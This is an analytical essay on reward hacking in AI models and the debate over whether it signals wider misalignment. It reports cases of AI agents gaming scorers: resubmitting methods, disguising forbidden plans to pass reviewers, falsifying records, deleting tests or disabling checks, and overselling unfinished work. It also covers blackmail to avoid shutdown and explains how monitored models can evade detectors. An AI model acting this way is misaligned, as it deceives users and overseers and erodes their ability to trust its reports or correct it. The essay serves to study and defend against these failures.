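The reward hacking benchmarks tested whether the model would pursue a high score at the expense of what the user wanted, or tamper with a rubric. Another test, hidden from the agents, used text adventure games in which reward conflicts with ethics. For all ten problems, including reward hacking, the highest-scoring method also improved on the original model in the hidden test.

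The fix for reward hacking also lowered the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by 10 points. The model still passed the study's check on general ability because the check used only 200 problems, too few to reliably detect drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

These benchmarks are also quite different from RLVR. They test how a model responds to tempting situations, whereas a coding model in training is rewarded for a successful exploit thousands of times. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether their improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. If that later training rewarded hacks, the model might relearn them, as Beigi and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model did within 22 steps.

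The agents also did some reward hacking. A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods they submitted. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same method in the hope of a luckier score. In others, agents copied the format of a benchmark or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the 39 became the reported fix for any of the ten problems. The monitor used the same model as the agents, so it may have missed kinds of cheating that the model doesn't recognise.

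### Judging a remedy by its own detector

Most of these remedies depend on detecting hacks, and researchers often use the same detector to measure success. Qwen's results are the clearest case, because the same monitor determined which runs to penalise and which to count as hacks in the table.

If we ignore false alarms, the measured hack rate is the true rate multiplied by the share of hacks that the detector catches. Suppose a model hacks in 40 per cent of runs and the detector catches 95 per cent of those hacks, so the measured rate is 38 per cent. After training with a penalty, the measured rate falls to 1.3 per cent. If the detector still catches 95 per cent of hacks, the true rate is about 1.4 per cent. But if the model has moved to hacks of which the detector catches only 10 per cent, the true rate is 13 per cent.

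The problem affects the two models in the comparison differently. The model trained without the monitor has no incentive to avoid it, so the detector probably works about as well on that model as it did during development. The monitored model gets more reward by avoiding detection, whether it stops hacking or finds a hack that isn't on the list. Qwen's regular updates to the list should help, but the new patterns come from hacks that the reviewing agent could recognise.

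Automated research could make this mistake easier to repeat, because agents can try hundreds of remedies and keep whichever scores best. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that such research could look compelling while containing serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a remedy that had failed. Chen and colleagues found a simple version of the problem in their study, where optimising against a single benchmark did not produce improvements that generalised.

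### What an independent test would need

The test has to use evidence that played no part in training the model or choosing the remedy. The gradient fingerprint study did this for its leaked answers by replacing the correct hint with a wrong one and asking the question again. A model that had solved the problem should still get it right, while one that had used the hint should now get it wrong. This works even when the model's reasoning looks convincing, but the researchers have to know where the leak is.

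To find unknown exploits, people could inspect a random sample of the passes that the detector did not flag. If they checked 300 and found no hacks, they could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the unflagged passes were hacks. This would address the doubt about Qwen's figures. The inspection would take a lot of work, and reviewers would need the full record of each run, since a copied fix can look identical to one the model worked out itself.

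The test should also include kinds of loophole that the remedy's designers never used. Reinforcement learning should then continue for a while, with exploiting these loopholes still earning reward, to see whether the model returns to hacking. Several runs are necessary because most runs in *Steering RL Training* either stayed almost free of hacking or ended with hack rates of 40 to 60 per cent.

Chen and colleagues came closer to this than most. They used one hidden benchmark to choose among the leading methods, then tested the chosen method with Petri, an automated auditor that had not been used in the choice. The resulting model behaved better than the original on nearly all of the ten problems. But Petri's auditor and judge were both Claude models, like the agents that had devised the methods, so all of them could miss the same things.

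Another option is to test the model on a task with no legitimate solution. Any success must then be a hack, so no detector has to interpret the model's behaviour. Anthropic added such a task to its pre-release tests in 2026, a cybersecurity exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, after investigating security incidents that it had not foreseen from its earlier audits. The task would have to look like ordinary work, or the model might recognise it as a test.

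## How far do the arguments from reward hacking to a wider alignment problem go?

Reward hacking shows that a model can learn what its developers want and still not do it. Several researchers go further and argue that flawed rewards favour scheming models, or that cheating by models will undermine AI safety research. The evidence only partly supports the premises of those arguments.

### Knowing what people want

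METR argues that understanding instructions is not enough to make a model follow them, contrary to what some people hope. Some models that cheat can tell that the user doesn't want them to, and they cheat anyway.

A single clear case is enough to establish that conclusion, and o3's ten "no" answers about its own cheating plan come close to being such a case. But it is unclear whether o3 used this knowledge when it acted. METR asked about a plan o3 had already written, and a model might judge a plan correctly afterwards without having considered the question while writing it.

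Ryan Greenblatt, who investigated the Hugging Face attack, describes a similar puzzle in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026). Claude Opus 4.5 often reported large tasks he gave it as complete when they were unfinished, but admitted this at once when he asked. He couldn't tell whether the model had the omission in mind when it wrote the report. Some of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote down their doubts before carrying on, so in those cases the knowledge was present but didn't change what they did.

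Developers might still be able to use a model's understanding, for instance by having one model label another's cheating and training against the labels. METR suggests this may not be easy, since cheating has persisted in models from several companies. It also offers the less worrying explanation that its tests probably resemble the environments that reward high scores more than those that teach models to follow instructions. In that case, teaching instruction-following in more varied environments might be enough to fix the problem.

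A commenter on *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate* treats the model's knowledge as the main source of hope. If a model knows that it is hacking, a developer who can't detect the hack might still get the model to act on that knowledge. This would help with future systems whose hacks people can't recognise. METR's argument would lose much of its practical importance if researchers did this without labelled examples of cheating and the model also stopped using exploits that nobody had checked for.

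### Do flawed rewards favour schemers?

METR sees a bigger risk in what training selects for. Its argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some training tasks reward a hack more reliably than honest work.
2. An aligned model that accepts correction is unlikely to use the hack. A misaligned model may use it, either out of habit or because a high reward protects its goals from further training.
3. Training makes whatever earns reward more common.
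4. Training therefore favours misaligned models over aligned ones.

Suppose a model works honestly in 99 per cent of its attempts and cheats in 1 per cent. Honest attempts pass 30 per cent of the time, and cheats pass 90 per cent of the time. If a developer trains the model in rounds to imitate its own answers that pass, the odds of cheating triple in each round. After five rounds the model cheats about 71 per cent of the time. If honest attempts also passed 90 per cent of the time, the odds would stay the same, so training favours cheating most on tasks that the model can't yet do well.

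The result is the same whatever the model's reason for cheating. The argument is weakest here because it depends on a link between cheating and general misalignment, and Yudelson and Ivanov's models learned many exploits but showed almost no wider misalignment. Inoculation prompting also weakens this link by telling the model that it may use a hack. An obedient model will then use it, so the reward no longer favours disobedience.

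Greenblatt adds that developers also apply selection pressure, because they keep the training methods whose models behave well in use. Combined with the pressure to earn reward in training, this favours a model that exploits its rewards in training but behaves well elsewhere. A schemer would do both, since high reward protects its goals and good behaviour avoids suspicion. A model whose bad habits were limited to training tasks would also do both, and Greenblatt accepts that schemers aren't the only possibility.

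He thinks inoculation might reduce this risk significantly, but less so if companies start training models on real use. An agent that has deleted a customer's file can't repeat the task with an inoculation prompt. The developer could add the prompt to the record afterwards, but the model would be learning from actions it took without the prompt.

#### What models have not done

In November 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-wrote *Catastrophic Goodhart*, argued in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?* that the classic theory of misalignment predicts a lot of hacking, but that empirically this does not occur. METR's results for o3 had already made this claim doubtful, and the incidents of 2026 made it harder to defend. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* (2026), which is also fairly optimistic about alignment, says that models now hack "with pretty alarming frequency" and treats this as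 a puzzle for the optimistic view, though it maintains that the behaviour doesn't look like scheming for power.

In a reply to Greenblatt's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Anthropic researcher Sam Marks says that current models don't scheme against oversight, and don't consistently pursue malign goals or plan how to cover up their mistakes. A few years earlier, he and many others had thought that models this capable might do these things. He agrees with Greenblatt that models oversell their work, but attributes this to learned habits, which are easier to detect and less dangerous than deliberate plots.

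Greenblatt agrees with much of this but disagrees about how much it should change anyone's mind. He would have given only about a 2 per cent chance that models at this level would be schemers, so finding none was almost exactly what he expected. That finding should be much more reassuring to someone who had expected scheming by now.

METR pointed out in 2025 that the known hacks were crude and that o3 described them openly. That is less true now. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify records during the Hugging Face attack, and in October 2026 METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. This still falls short of scheming, because most of the agents' falsification was meant to get past the scorer.

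Evan Hubinger, also of Anthropic, thinks reward hacking reveals little about the hardest part of alignment. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he counts it among the problems that developers can detect and train away, and he expects them to do so. He worries more about training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, where gaining money and influence helps a model succeed. In early 2024 he gave a 20 to 25 per cent chance that this kind of training would produce misaligned agents with catastrophic results. He still considered it the most concerning possibility in late 2025, when models had received very little such training.

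If Hubinger is right, we could infer little about later systems from either today's failures or a fix for today's hacks. METR's selection argument would be weaker if models trained for a long time on many rewarded exploits, without inoculation, still behaved well on unrelated, ungraded work. Yudelson and Ivanov's result is some evidence of this, although they thought their training might have been too weak to show a wider effect.

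### Would cheating slow alignment research most?

Cheating could hold back alignment research while capability research continues, and METR considers this the most plausible way for cheating to cause direct harm once models are in use. One plan for aligning very capable systems is to have AI do much of the alignment research, ideally before AI can do all the work of making new models more capable. Capability research has solid measures of success, such as how fast a kernel runs. Alignment research has fewer, so cheating there is harder to notice.

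In a 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt also describes AI research as "pretty verifiable". Good measures don't prevent cheating, though, since all of o3's hacks on RE-Bench were on AI research tasks with a score. The argument depends on how soon people discover the cheating. A fake kernel fails as soon as somebody tries to use it, but a misleading alignment result could go unnoticed for much longer.

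Differences in how often reviewers catch cheating can compound when projects build on earlier results. Suppose agents cheat in 20 per cent of projects in both capability and alignment research, and reviewers catch 95 per cent of the cheating in capability research but only half of it in alignment research. Cheating would then account for about 1 per cent of accepted capability results and 11 per cent of accepted alignment results. If a project relied on ten accepted results from its own field, the chance that all ten were free of cheating would be 88 per cent in capability research and 31 per cent in alignment research.

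Greenblatt's evidence for such a difference comes from his own work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. It is detailed, but he is one person and often gives models unusually hard tasks. He saw more cheating when a task was very difficult and no program could grade it cleanly. On some sets of tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. When he had models build software exploits, for example, they sometimes simulated most of the attack and presented it as a complete success.

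He also used separate AI reviewers, but they sometimes believed misleading write-ups, occasionally even when he had told them exactly what kind of cheating to look for. His remedies, which combined prompts with reviewers, solved about 80 per cent of one problem and half of another, and he had to use his own judgement to set them up.

Other sciences have this difficulty too. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* quotes Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physicist who wrote a paper with Claude. Schwartz found that the model had adjusted parameters to make plots match, and had left out some uncertainties because they looked too large, then smoothed the resulting curve. He decided he had to check every step himself.

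None of this requires a malicious model. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* describes an AI that largely tries to help, but whose drive to score well makes its safety research too sloppy to reduce risk. Greenblatt calls a future full of such work "Slopolis". He thinks this problem probably harms safety research only modestly more than capability research at present, but expects the difference to grow.

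#### How much alignment research can be measured

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disputes the premise that alignment results are so hard to check. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), he lists several areas where researchers can measure progress. For example, automated auditors can score how well a model behaves, and automated attacks can test the safeguards around it. For other areas, he suggests writing a rubric, optimising against it and revising it until it is hard to hack.

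He also argues that people only need to build an AI researcher about as good as they are and trust it to continue, rather than align a superintelligence directly. They should be able to read and understand that researcher's work. Judgements of research taste take up very little of his team's time, so automating everything else would still help a lot.

This is a good reply for part of the field, but a measurable result can still be a proxy. Mahmoud and colleagues found that training against rubrics made answers longer and less accurate even with a strong verifier, and Chen and colleagues' research agents resubmitted methods to try for a higher score by chance. Leike himself says that his team spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks" but made little progress on them.

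Another problem, raised by a commenter on Leike's essay, is that copies of one model may all make the same mistake, whereas human scientists catch one another's mistakes partly because they make different ones. Research also requires judgements throughout a project, from which results to plot to which patterns deserve attention, so a reviewer can't check them separately.

Even Marks, who is more optimistic than Greenblatt about current models, doesn't think they are aligned enough to automate alignment research.

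#### Commercial pressure

Companies have good commercial reasons to stop models from cheating, because customers want code that works. A reader commenting on METR's post recalls that Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept proposing to delete tests or turn off checks. According to the reader, Claude 4 did such things about 80 per cent less on Anthropic's own benchmarks, an improvement probably needed to keep the product useful. The reader expected the remaining cheating to become subtler.

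Companies also act when incidents embarrass them. Anthropic paused some of its riskier reinforcement learning in 2026, and *Anthropic has some alignment problems* repeats second-hand reports that it had also paused purchases from some training data suppliers.

In April 2026 Greenblatt gave a 70 per cent chance that the misbehaviour he had seen would be greatly reduced within a year, and a 45 per cent chance that it would almost disappear. He had been too optimistic before, when he thought reward hacking would be easy to train away and so expected companies not to release models that obviously did it.

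He doubts whether commercial fixes will carry over to alignment research. A company might collect better labels for coding tasks, or concentrate on measures that are easy to check. Either could make its models good at capability research without making them more honest about confusing theoretical questions. A method that taught models to generalise honesty broadly would help much more, at least if the models weren't already scheming.

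The argument would therefore be much weaker if a model that became more honest about its code also became more honest about research that only experts can judge. Researchers could test this by giving agents alignment and capability projects whose correct results the researchers already know, and comparing how often reviewers catch the cheating in each.

### What a good score is worth

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, argue that reward-seeking makes the tests meant to detect it less reliable. An alignment test rewards good behaviour, so a reward-seeking model that realises this may score well even if it would behave badly elsewhere. The score then no longer distinguishes it from an aligned model.

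They compare this to an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right. While the coin stays there, this agent behaves just like one that is trying to reach the coin, so a tester has to move the coin to tell them apart.

Passing an alignment test is weaker evidence of alignment the more often a reward-seeking model would also pass. Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to be aligned or reward-seeking, and an aligned model passes 98 per cent of the time. If a reward-seeking model passes 30 per cent of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model is aligned from 50 to 77 per cent. If a reward-seeking model passes 95 per cent of the time, a pass raises that chance only to 51 per cent.

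A reward-seeking model can fail such a test if it is wrong about what the grader rewards. In an honesty test, the late o3 checkpoint broke its promise far more often when researchers had trained it to believe the grader rewarded finished tasks than when they had trained it to believe the grader rewarded honesty. The argument will therefore matter more as models get better at guessing what a test rewards. A failed test is still useful evidence of a problem.

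Training against bad behaviour may not solve this. Højmark and colleagues warn that it could change what the model believes the grader wants without changing its reasons for behaving well.

Some models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra on the Frontier Hazard Tracker, now cheat very rarely even on tests run by outsiders. An outside test makes it harder for a developer to choose tasks that make its model look good, but the model may still recognise that it is being tested and cheat less for that reason.

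Leike has better evidence on this point. Anthropic found that one dataset had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more aware of evaluations, and removed that dataset from training. The model ended up less aware and less misaligned. If it had behaved well mainly because it recognised the tests, lower awareness should have made its behaviour worse. Other changes during training could have hidden such an effect, but Leike's best guess is that awareness plays a fairly minor role in how Anthropic's models behave. He doesn't claim to know whether the same is true of other companies' models.

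Leike reports that automated audits found Opus 4.5 better aligned than its predecessors, but Greenblatt found it much worse in use than Anthropic's published assessment had led him to expect. Both can be right, because the audits Leike describes use scenarios such as an imminent shutdown, while Greenblatt's complaints are mostly about overselling on long, difficult jobs. A test that doesn't cover a behaviour is a poor guide to it, even if the model isn't optimising for its grader.

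To weaken Højmark and colleagues' argument, researchers would need to show that models with a large grader gap behave just as well when they believe nobody will grade their work. Good scores would then predict behaviour in ordinary use, whatever the models' reasons for earning them.

### Have remedies kept pace?

In a briefing that Rogero published in September 2026, MIRI argues that nobody has found a remedy for reward hacking that remains effective as capabilities grow rapidly. Making environments harder to exploit helps, but more capable models have more ways to cheat, and developers usually can't block them all. Rogero also finds gaps in penalties, chain-of-thought monitoring and inoculation, and says researchers don't understand well why inoculation works.

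This fairly describes the remedies available at the time. Forecasting that they will fall behind also requires assuming that growing capability creates exploits faster than developers can close them. Rogero thinks cheating has become more sophisticated, but he accepts that results are mixed on whether more capable models cheat more often.

Leike offers the main counterexample. He had been nervous about alignment in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were lying or exploiting tests. Results in Anthropic's automated audits then improved from Claude Opus 4 in May to Sonnet 4.5 in September and Opus 4.5 in November, even as reinforcement learning expanded. He says fairly simple additions to the training data and prompts almost eliminated one kind of misbehaviour, which included blackmail to avoid being shut down.

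Forecasts based on capability alone are also unreliable, because results differ widely between developers on the Frontier Hazard Tracker and EleutherAI had trouble making Qwen models hack at all.

METR argued, before most of these improvements, that a fall in visible cheating should prompt closer checks. Penalising the hacks a monitor catches also rewards those it misses, so METR prefers to use detected hacks to repair the scoring program. Hubinger adds that the misaligned behaviour found so far has been easy to verify, often because the model wrote down its reasoning, and that more capable models may hide such behaviour better. Leike agrees that the methods he describes depend on people being able to understand what a model does, and he calls aligning superhuman systems an unsolved problem.

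Developers also combine remedies, so a fault in any one matters less. If three remedies each stopped 80 per cent of hacks and failed independently, fewer than 1 per cent of hacks would get past all three. But if the same hacks defeated every remedy, 20 per cent would still get through. A more capable model might find more hacks that defeat every remedy, and people can already find such hacks. In 2026, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and, METR reports, discovered several new vulnerabilities.

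The most useful test would be to apply the same set of fixes to several generations of models. If the hack rate stayed low, and people who inspected the unflagged work confirmed this, MIRI's forecast would be much less convincing. If each generation needed new fixes to reach the same rate, the forecast would be more convincing, and the size of those fixes would give some idea of how long developers could keep up.
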